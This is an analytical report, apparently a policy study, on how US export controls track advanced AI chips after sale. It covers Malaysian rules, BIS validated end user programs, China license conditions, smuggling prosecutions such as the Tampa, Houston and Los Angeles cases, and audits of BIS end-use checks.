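The Malaysian permit applies only to chips that leave the country or pass through it, so it does not give the government a list of the chips that arrive and stay. This became a problem when the US rules changed. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that on November 18, 2026, Malaysia said data centers there must comply with the US rules. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify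 117 approved data-center projects once Washington had formally told it what the rules required.

Two weeks later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing NVIDIA's advanced chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper customer records. Malaysian customs presumably has a declaration for each shipment, but a tariff code for computers does not distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones.

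The US government will have some of these names, because license applications identify buyers in Malaysia and the exclusion gives BIS a source on deliveries to American companies there. Neither will help much with chips that arrived before November 19, because until then a sale to a Malaysian buyer without a Chinese parent needed no license in practice. NVIDIA and the integrators probably have the best records of those chips, but the records cover only the customers they know.

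Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it enforces export controls agreed among many countries but is not obliged to enforce those that one country adopts alone, although it expects companies to take account of foreign rules that apply to them. That February, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where AI servers would go. The charges rested on alleged false statements and did not require proof of a breach of US export law. Such charges may not apply to a reseller who makes no promise to the supplier.

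Taiwan requires permits to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese technology companies, to the list of foreign entities for which its exporters need approval. That list names individual entities, whereas the US rule covers every company with a Chinese parent. A new subsidiary could therefore need a US license to buy a Taiwanese-built server before the subsidiary appears on any Taiwanese list.

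### One server, six handovers

Suppose an integrator in Texas builds a server with eight top-tier accelerators, which goes through six handovers over several years. None of the companies has a Chinese parent or rents computing to Chinese customers. "Reported" means that somebody files information about the transaction with the US government without needing its permission.

| Handover | Type of transfer | Result under US law |
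|---|---|---|
| 1. The integrator sells the server to a cloud company in Virginia | Domestic sale | Neither |
| 2. The cloud company sells it, used, to a reseller in Ohio | Domestic resale | Neither |
| 3. The reseller sells it to a Japanese-owned company in Osaka | Export | Reported, in the ordinary export filing |
| 4. The Osaka company sells it to an American company's data center in Johor | Reexport | Reported, under the exclusion |
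| 5. The American company sells it to a Malaysian hosting firm | In-country transfer | Licensed |
| 6. The hosting firm hands it to a Malaysian scrapper | Depends on what the scrapper does | Neither if the scrapper destroys it; licensed if it goes to a new user |

The first two handovers would still need no license if the buyer in Ohio were a subsidiary of a Shanghai company, because the headquarters rule applies only outside the United States. The sellers would break the law only if they knew an illegal export would follow. The third handover, however, would need a license if the Osaka company had a Chinese parent.

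The server first appears in the US government's files at the third handover. The filing names the Ohio reseller and the buyer in Osaka, but not the integrator or the cloud company that used the server for its first few years. Without a serial number to connect the filing with the Osaka company's report, an official would have to compare companies, models, quantities and dates. That may be easy for a single unusual machine, but much harder if the reseller had sent 40 identical servers to three customers.

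Whether a transfer needs a US license depends heavily on the buyer, as the fourth and fifth handovers show. The server goes to Malaysia without a license because an American company will use it. When that company sells it to the firm next door, the sale needs US government approval, even though the server may move only a few meters. Malaysia's own permit rule does not apply because the server stays in the country.

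Scrapping is the hardest case to classify. A handover counts as an in-country transfer only if the end use or end user changes, and a recycler that shreds a server arguably never uses it. If the recycler instead removes the accelerators and sells them in working order, the buyer is a new end user and the sale needs a license. The pickup and paperwork may look the same to the hosting firm in either case. Whether the law required a license depends on what the recycler does afterward, and nobody has to report that the accelerators were destroyed.

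## What must approved buyers promise and report?

A buyer of AI chips can owe duties to the US government long after the chips arrive. Some buyers take these on by becoming a validated end user (VEU), a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive certain controlled items without a license for each shipment. Others accept them as conditions of an individual license. In both cases BIS has written promises from a known buyer, but those promises do not bind later holders of the chips.

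### The data center program of 2024

BIS has run a VEU program for buyers in China and India since 2007, mainly for companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment. In October 2024 it added a version for data centers (Federal Register, 2024), which lets approved operators receive accelerators and most other controlled data center equipment. This version covers every country where advanced chips need a license, except those under a US arms embargo. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) review the operator thoroughly at the start, and exporters can then ship under one general authorization.

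An applicant must list the controlled items it wants and explain why it needs them. It must give the address of every site, its owners, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or companies on the Entity List. It must also describe its physical security, staff access, network and cybersecurity, and estimate how much computing each intended use requires. It must name its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevents this, and plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a statement accepting the program's rules, including on-site reviews by US officials.

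BIS also considers whether the host government has given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. It expects the government to approach the Commerce and State Departments to provide these assurances.

BIS expected ten applications and allowed each the usual half hour of paperwork, which would not go far toward writing a cybersecurity plan.

BIS sends a successful applicant a letter that lists the permitted items and any conditions. For example, the operator may have to refuse access to anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or limit the computing it supplies to "entities or countries of concern". The facts in the application also count as continuing statements, so the operator must promptly report any material change. A takeover is probably a material change, even if it does not count as a transfer.

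### Twice-yearly inventories

The operator reports to BIS every six months. It gives its current inventory of the items it received under the program, when they arrived and who received them. It also describes how it is using the computing and lists its customers and what each one does. The report for the first half of the year is due on July 15, and the second on January 15.

Companies that ship to the operator from outside the United States report on the same schedule, giving the quantity, value and classification of what they sent. Shipments from the United States appear in ordinary export filings. BIS can therefore check the operator's list of arrivals against a second source. If a Taiwanese integrator reports 1,000 servers and the operator lists 980, an official can ask about the other 20.

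BIS relies solely on the operator's reports to learn that servers have left the building. If 20 servers leave on July 1, the first inventory that should show them missing is due on January 15, 198 days later. The rule does not require serial numbers in the inventory, although BIS could ask for them in the approval letter. Without them, an operator could replace a missing server with another of the same model and report the same total.

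BIS already requires a record of departures for chips that move through factories and warehouses under its manufacturing exception, which the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created and BIS kept in November 2026. Companies that use the exception must be able to account for the number of items that enter and leave each facility, and must update their records at least every six months. A similar record for data centers would show officials when a machine left, which a periodic total can't.

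A validated end user has less freedom to move its chips than an American company using the exclusion for Malaysia. It may use them only at its approved sites. It can move them between those sites within the same country, but needs separate permission to send them abroad or sell them to another company in that country.

These duties can end while the chips are still in use. If BIS stops requiring a license to ship an item to an approved buyer's location, the program's conditions on items already delivered there lapse. Officials can still review the records of the earlier shipments.

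### Universal and national status

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, split the data center program into universal and national VEUs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes universal VEUs as companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. They could have built data centers around the world under a single authorization. National VEUs, from other countries, could have built in specified locations. Neither kind could have built in an arms-embargoed country, and companies headquartered in one could not have applied, according to a summary on JD Supra.

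Applicants needed a track record in security, export compliance and respect for human rights, or at least a credible plan for them. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* shows that these requirements were still in the regulations in August 2026.

The same rule required much less of companies from allied countries buying chips for use there. The buyer would have had to make a one-time promise not to pass the chips to companies outside the allied group without permission. Sellers would have had to send that promise to BIS only if the buyer's cumulative purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 52,700 chips with a TPP of 4,800. For this purpose, BIS defined the buyer as the company that owned the chips, so an operator that only housed them would not have had to make the promise.

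### After November 2026

The universal and national versions have probably disappeared, because the November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It is less clear whether the original 2024 data center program survives. It predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so repealing that rule would not by itself abolish it. But the November rule also amended Part 748 of the EAR, which contains the program, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the changes does not mention validated end users. An operator should check the amended text before relying on the program. The program's status matters most to operators without an American parent in the five newly restricted countries, because they now need licenses and the program would suit them well.

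There is no clear evidence that BIS has ever admitted a data center. The agency is supposed to list approved centers in its regulations by name and location. The list it published with the 2024 rule contained only members of the older program, as expected on the new program's first day.

### How approval ends

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a company's status, in whole or in part. Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS removed three memory-chip plants in China, run by the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix, from the older program at the end of 2025. BIS had announced the decision about four months earlier, saying it intended to license what the plants needed for their existing operations, but not expansion or upgrades.

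The plants lost their standing approval for future shipments and kept the equipment they already had. Similarly, a data center operator removed from the program would find new chips harder to get, but BIS has no power to collect the operator's existing chips from another country.

### License conditions for China

The January 2026 policy that opened a path for selling NVIDIA's H200 to China sets detailed conditions on the sale but covers the years afterward in much less detail. As published in the Federal Register (2026), the policy also covers AMD's MI325X and limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. BIS can still refuse any application, and it expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

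An independent laboratory tests each shipment in the United States to check that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, with no controlling owner from China or another arms-embargoed country and no financial stake in the sale. It may test only a sample from each batch, so if BIS wanted a serial number for every chip, someone would have to scan the chips outside the sample.

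Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, which also exposes them to a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for chips that will stay in American data centers. President Trump linked the tariff to an earlier plan to let H200s go to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The route through the United States should also give customs officials an import record and an export record for the same shipment.

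The policy also caps a seller's exports of a chip to China and Macau at half the computing power the seller has shipped to US customers, for use in the United States, since the chip's launch. A company that has shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers could send up to 100,000 to China. The formula uses sales figures and does not account for later resales. If a cloud company in Virginia sells its H200s to a firm in Osaka, they apparently still count as US shipments. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.

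The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no barred user will have remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening to BIS. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote customers from Macau and seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean listing almost every customer. A buyer that rents out computing power also may not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license unless BIS agrees.

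The policy is strictest on resale. It applies only to direct exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for reexports to China and transfers within China. A company in Beijing that lawfully buys H200s will therefore have almost no lawful way to sell them to another Chinese company when it upgrades. It can keep using them, store them or scrap them, but by then an unlawful buyer may be offering a good price for them.

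The table compares the published terms. BIS can add further conditions to an approval letter or an individual license.

| | Data center VEU, 2024 rule | License for China, January 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Review before delivery | Operator, sites, security, customers, host government | Chip performance, US supply, buyer's security and screening, remote customers |
| Limit on quantity | None | Half of US shipments, by TPP |
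| Regular reports after delivery | Inventory, use and customers, twice a year | None |
| Consent to US on-site reviews | Yes | None |
| Sale to another company | Separate authorization | New license, with a presumption of denial |

BIS says it will routinely check whether the certifications for China are accurate, using any method it considers appropriate. It would rely mostly on information that was, at best, correct on the day of export.

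### Large purchases in the Gulf

In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to each buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements that the department called rigorous. The announcement did not detail those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the companies report serial numbers or how often American officials may visit.

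In July 2026, BIS eased its general treatment of the UAE by removing it from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which reflect concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missile technology. Access to AI chips is still limited to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The plans for Abu Dhabi include a one-gigawatt AI data center within a five-gigawatt cluster. If each accelerator needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, one gigawatt would power about 500,000 accelerators. Even an inventory that was 99.9 percent accurate could have incorrect records for about 500 of them.

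### How far the promises reach

The best argument for approving buyers in advance is that BIS learns who they are and gets their consent to inspections. A validated end user that refused to let US officials in would break the terms of its status. Just ten approved operators, a small share of all buyers, could hold much of the world's supply of chips.

The threat of losing approval also gives an operator a strong reason to comply if it wants the next generation of accelerators. That reason weakens if the company is failing, leaving the business or planning to buy its next chips elsewhere, which is also when it is likely to sell the chips it has.

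Most of the information BIS receives comes from the buyer. Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a buyer's certification does not outweigh other signs that it is false, and cites recent enforcement actions as evidence. BIS should read inventories and customer lists with the same caution. Sellers' reports help BIS check which chips arrived, but a false report about which chips remain could go unnoticed until an inspection.

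The weakest point is resale by an approved operator. If the operator asks permission to sell, BIS can examine the new buyer and attach conditions. If it sells without asking, the new holder has made no promises to BIS and may not know that the seller made any. General Prohibition Ten would apply to the new holder only if it knew of the violation. BIS could narrow this gap without writing a new rule by using approval letters to require operators to report each transfer of chips within days, with serial numbers and the recipient's name. An operator that meant to hide a sale would still leave it out of its reports.

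## How do chips pass from a lawful buyer to an unknown one?

In the smuggling cases that US prosecutors have brought since late 2025, the chips usually left the record through an ordinary sale. A company openly bought or tried to buy accelerators, and someone then falsified the customer, destination or description for the next step. Sellers further up the chain had little chance of noticing, because each mainly checks its own customer.

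### What each seller checks

NVIDIA sells new chips to integrators and to authorized distributors, which have contracts to resell its products. Before a sale, a careful seller compares the buyer's name with government blacklists, asks where the machines will run and what they will be used for, and may ask the buyer to sign a certificate. The distributor checks the reseller, and the reseller checks the next customer, so on smaller orders NVIDIA depends on what its distributors and integrators tell it.

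Court papers about one failed order show how these checks work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Of these servers, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China or any other country with heightened export requirements. In January 2024 he made a partial payment of more than $20 million.

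The hardware company grew suspicious that month while arranging a compliance review. English had asked it to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to an email thread. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February, the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user but could not, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers from the same hardware company for a second Thai company, but that deal also failed.

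The certificate did little to protect the seller. English signed it at the start, and the order went ahead for three months until somebody noticed who was on an email. Other documents were no more reliable. In June 2023, when Kelly passed on a request for details of English's company, its customers and its revenue, English replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. Trying to contact the end user was a better check because it did not depend on papers from English.

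A manufacturer usually knows much less about where its products go after delivery. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said servers found in Shanghai traced back to a customer in Malaysia, but that it did not know how they had reached China. The company's sales file identified the first buyer but did not record any later transfers.

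### Where the paperwork became false

In the Thai case, the false statement came with the order, so no chips were lost. In three other cases, prosecutors allege that the goods had already passed through at least one real sale.

In the Tampa case, Bitworks, a hardware distributor in Alabama, lawfully acquired NVIDIA accelerators and sold them to Janford Realtor in Tampa, Tom's Hardware reported. Janford had never taken part in a real estate transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that prosecutors allege Janford's two owners and a third man found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another American company. The group allegedly sent 400 NVIDIA A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January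 2025. Investigators stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and one of 50 H200s.

The sale from Alabama to Tampa needed no export license and no report. An outsider would have found it strange for a real estate company to buy hundreds of data center chips, but nobody outside the deal had to see the invoice. Bitworks founder Brian Raymond was best placed to object, but prosecutors charged him as a member of the conspiracy. The group allegedly lied to the government about where the chips were going, but only after this sale.

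In the Houston case, Operation Gatekeeper, the records became false in stages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes straw buyers who allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers at several American warehouses then replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN". Finally, the export papers listed the chips as generic computer parts.

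By then the paperwork listed the wrong customer, manufacturer and product, so an official could not have matched the export filing to NVIDIA's sales file. The GPUs would still have reported their original serial numbers, but only when installed in a working machine.

The receiving side allegedly ran its own checks. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan, who headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, recruited people to inspect the mislabeled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Smugglers, too, need to know that the boxes contain what they paid for, so someone may have had a fairly good record of these chips that no government could consult.

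In the Los Angeles case, Greg Lui, the owner of the reseller EarthMade Computer in the City of Industry, California, allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with documents that named permissible end users. Neither country required a license for such shipments at the time, so naming a false end user was enough to make them look lawful.

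Investigators learned more from the payments than from the shipping papers. Two shipping companies in Malaysia sent EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods, so payments of that size suggest a buyer whom the papers did not name. US export filings have no field for the payer. Prosecutors also cite transfers from China of more than $3.89 million in the Tampa case and more than $50 million in the Houston case. Banks may hold some of the best evidence about who really bought the chips, although they rarely know which machines a payment was for.

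Under the November 2026 rule, a shipment like EarthMade's would need a license, so BIS could examine the Malaysian buyer before the servers left. But an applicant can name a false end user on a license application as easily as on a shipping document, so the benefit depends on whether BIS verifies the end user.

### Counting the cases

Press counts of the recent prosecutions differ because they include different cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counted 11 people in four cases, excluding the Thai case. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) included that case and counted 14 people. Both counts cover the case against people linked to the server maker Super Micro, in which inspectors allegedly saw dummy machines in place of real ones.

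On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant to the Super Micro case, accusing him of hiding orders for the Singapore company Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). That brings the total to 15 people charged in five cases, plus Hao Global, the company at the center of the Houston case.

| Case | People charged | Main sum | Known status |
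|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 4 | $3.89 million in transfers from China | At least one guilty plea |
| Houston | 3, plus a company | At least $160 million in chips exported or nearly exported | One person and the company pleaded guilty; charges against two others |
| Thailand | 3 | $170 million order, never completed | Charges filed in March 2026 |
| Super Micro | 4 | $510 million in servers allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea; charges against three others |
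| Los Angeles | 1 | More than $300 million in servers | Indictment in September 2026 |

The Tampa plea came on the same day as the new Super Micro charges (Axelbank, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, 2026). In the Super Micro case, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, two months before prosecutors announced the operation. According to EconoTimes, the records of the five cases also include judgments and a decision to exclude key evidence. The remaining charges are allegations.

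The figures for the Tampa, Houston, Super Micro and Los Angeles cases should not be added together because they measure different things. The Tampa figure is money received, for example, while the Houston figure includes chips that never left the country. Officials seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the Houston operation. Dennis adds the figures to get about $974 million, but acknowledges the difference.

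The count also depends on the starting date. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles accused two people of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Including that earlier case would raise the total to 17 people.

The law allows up to 20 years in prison for each export violation, but actual sentences can be far shorter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. One case is too little to show how courts will treat larger schemes.

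On August 24, 2026, Taiwan's Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people over 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips, alleging that 74 of the servers had entered China, EconoTimes reports. At eight chips per server, that would be 592 of 1,040 chips. An investigator could not identify the 74 servers from a record that listed only "130 servers".

### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate of smuggling, by Grunewald and Fist, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models (with a range of 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the computing power it acquired for running them (with a range of 1 to 30 percent).

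Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model that allowed for doubts about whether the reports were true. Their evidence included online listings and reporting by six news outlets. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. A startup founder in China guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s.

These inputs are weak. Many of the figures come from people in the trade, who may exaggerate to attract customers or understate their business to avoid attention. Two reporters may hear about the same shipment from different middlemen, so it may be counted twice. The founder guessed how many chips were in the country, including any that arrived before 2024, while the estimate covers only those that arrived in one year.

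Extrapolating a total from news reports is also hard, because nobody knows what share of the smuggled chips reporters found. Suppose they had reliably documented 20,000 chips. The total would be 140,000 if they had found one in seven, but 40,000 if they had found half.

In their summary, Grunewald and Fist allow for as few as 10,000 chips, but they later write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000. The summary's wider range fits the quality of the evidence better.

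Grunewald and Fist cite reports that smuggled chips cost only slightly more in China than lawful chips did in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. If smuggling were rare and difficult, buyers would probably have had to pay much more. The low prices therefore suggest a substantial trade, but they don't show its size, because prices could also have stayed low for other reasons, such as buyers being able to rent computing power abroad.

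The Los Angeles case, which became public more than a year after the estimate, makes the low end of the range look too low. EarthMade allegedly paid about $7.6 million for one order of 27 servers, or $281,000 each. At that price, the $176 million from Malaysia would buy about 625 servers, or 5,000 accelerators if each server held eight. If all of them went to China, a single reseller would have supplied half of the low estimate for 2024 in ten months.

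More recent figures are also large but no easier to convert into chips. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, September 2026) describes an investigation that found billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had been sold to China. At the $50,000 per chip implied by the reported order for 2,400 H100s, each billion dollars would buy 20,000 chips. Newer chips cost more, so the actual count could be lower.

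### The dispute over NVIDIA's diligence

The prosecutions have raised the question of how much NVIDIA should have noticed. In *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, published in October, Dent (2026) wrote that US officials had reportedly found gaps in the company's due diligence on smuggling. On November 30 NVIDIA announced a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. EconoTimes reported that Huang was due to attend a House session on December 1 and a Senate hearing on December 3, both on export controls. According to Faisal, the White House had been playing down the danger from leaked chips.

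Neither NVIDIA nor Super Micro is a defendant in the Super Micro case, and NVIDIA maintains that illicit trade would burden its business. But a company can stay within the criminal law and still learn much less about its customers than it could. Grunewald and Fist cite a Senate subcommittee's staff report of December 2024, which recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate clear warning signs. The definition of knowledge already covers deliberate avoidance of the facts, so BIS could arguably do some of this without a new law.

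The Thai case supports the demand for more checking, since an attempt to verify one end user helped stop a $170 million order. The attempt presumably cost very little compared with the value of the servers. The case also shows that sellers could share more information. The hardware company could recognize English when he returned with a second Thai company, but another seller might not have known that his first order had failed. Sellers would need legal protection before they exchanged such warnings, because an honest buyer can also fail a check.

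The Tampa and Los Angeles cases are more favorable to NVIDIA. In both, prosecutors accuse the reseller's owner, so asking the reseller to vouch for its customers would have achieved nothing. NVIDIA would have needed the customers' names and an independent way to check them. Janford's name alone would probably have prompted questions, but a false end user in Malaysia would have been harder to detect from California.

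The new officer could close part of this gap by requiring distributors to disclose their customers and to make resellers do the same. Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip companies pass their diligence requirements down the chain this way and tell BIS which measures they have taken. Small resellers would object to revealing their customers to a much larger supplier. An independent auditor could hold the customers' names and alert NVIDIA only to suspicious ones, though somebody would have to pay the auditor and decide what counted as suspicious.

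### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have also followed some shipments without relying on sellers. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the practice, that officials had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted to China. One shipment in 2024 had trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside some of the servers.

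A tracker can show that a server bound for Malaysia has moved on to China, even if every document is false. This helps build a criminal case, but officials must already suspect a shipment before they choose to track it. A tracker also records only location, so if a server changes owners inside a warehouse in Johor, the reported address stays the same and the new owner remains unknown.

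## Can inspectors tell whether exported chips are still where they should be?

Inspectors can easily count servers, but it is much harder for them to establish that these are the servers an exporter shipped and that the accelerators inside work, because they often lack the necessary records. BIS also has few inspectors and has sometimes failed to act on their findings.

### How a check works

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. A pre-license check establishes whether the buyer is genuine before the goods leave. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, so it can reveal missing chips.

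The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the procedure. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. If a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist asks the exporter for the license, the export filing, the waybill, the purchase order or invoice and, if possible, pictures of the goods. BIS does not require these papers before a visit.

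The buyer normally knows that inspectors are coming. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspector arranges a date through the US embassy and the host government. Most inspectors are export control officers, who are BIS employees posted abroad. In countries that no officer covers, special agents fly in from the United States.

An inspector on site compares the goods with the paperwork and checks that the buyer is using them as intended. Export filings omit serial numbers, so an inspector with only a filing and an invoice could count the Dublin company's 64 servers in Malaysia but couldn't show that they were the ones that left the factory.

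The inspector then writes a trip report and recommends a rating. A check is "favorable" if the buyer is complying and "unfavorable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation. It is "unverified" if the inspector could not finish, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at the address. The specialist has five days to record the result, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

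After an unfavorable rating, BIS is supposed to open a preliminary investigation. If a buyer refuses an inspection, BIS is supposed to put it on an internal watch list, which triggers extra screening of license applications. BIS may also add the buyer to its public Unverified List, which brings further restrictions and scrutiny. Neither listing gives inspectors access to the site, and both affect only the buyer's future orders. Approved data-center operators, by contrast, have agreed in advance to admit US officials.

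### Eleven officers for the whole world

BIS told the Office of Inspector General that in fiscal 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst across ten locations, three of which had opened in 2022. Two special agents based in the United States made additional trips. BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in those two years, or about 1,500 a year, covering every kind of controlled good worldwide. If the 11 officers had made every visit themselves, each would have made about 136 a year.

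BIS said that staffing and travel funds limit the number of checks. Congress has since provided more money to hire officers for places with poor coverage. Money alone may not be enough, since GAO, Congress's audit agency, called for better workforce planning at the Commerce Department in *Export Controls* (2025). In *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), the law firm Torres Trade Law told clients to expect tougher enforcement.

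Nobody knows how many checks would be enough. The inspector general asked BIS to estimate the number, and BIS refused. It argued that priorities change and that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush their visits. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets itself a target for checks in its annual performance plan. BIS is right that quotas can encourage careless work, but it could estimate how many checks are needed without making that number a quota. Without an estimate, Congress can't judge how much the new officers will improve safety.

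### What auditors found in China and Hong Kong

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General published a second audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*. The auditors examined the records of all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and interviewed the staff responsible.

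| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 1 in 14,600 |

These rates understate inspection coverage because the export totals include farm products and many other goods that BIS has no reason to inspect. BIS pointed this out when the May audit made a similar comparison. Inspectors may have visited a much larger share of AI servers, but neither audit counted those servers separately.

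According to the records, BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open, and nobody had carried out 23 of them. Those 23 covered goods worth $1.75 million in total, roughly the price of four to seven AI servers. BIS had the auditors redact the types of goods, so outsiders can't tell whether any were chips.

The other 76 checks had missed BIS's deadlines for closing. A specialist should send a favorable result to a supervisor within ten days of receiving it, and any other result within five. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years.

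The delays held up later action. BIS failed to open preliminary investigations after five of the checks, and it failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list after 13. Those parties could have applied for more American goods without the extra screening that listed parties get. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau's case system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to look up each check individually.

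BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations: to monitor end-use checks from approval to closure and to report on them regularly to the head of enforcement. It rejected the conclusion that its enforcement for China was inadequate, because end-use checks are only one part of that work. The Office of Inspector General agreed, but called the checks BIS's primary means of verifying that buyers have not diverted their goods.

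### What the Russia and Belarus audit adds

The May audit looked more closely at how BIS chooses its targets and what evidence it keeps. Eight specialists selected the checks related to Russia and Belarus, and most did not indicate that they used the bureau's targeting guidelines. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists worked largely from spreadsheets, searching millions of shipping records by hand.

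Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping papers or inspection evidence in the case system. Specialists later found additional documents for 79 of them, but they couldn't find even the trip report for seven checks. This matters for AI chips because a later inspector would need the earlier inspector's list or photographs to tell whether the servers were the same ones as last year.

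BIS defended the program by citing its results. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 132, or almost 20 percent, ended without a favorable rating. Only 38 checks, or 6 percent of the total, were rated unfavorable, and inspectors couldn't complete the other 94. BIS chose these shipments because they looked risky, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate for shipments in general.

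The follow-up was unreliable here too. BIS never added 15 of the 94 unverified parties to its watch list, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. One company supposedly in Hong Kong did not answer BIS and had no premises there. The inspector recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

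An investigation can also stall after BIS opens it. According to International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026), CBS News reported that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into diverted NVIDIA chips had made no progress and that frustrated investigators had begun sending cases to the FBI. CBS's four anonymous sources blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose spokesman called the allegations "completely false".

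### The Super Micro case

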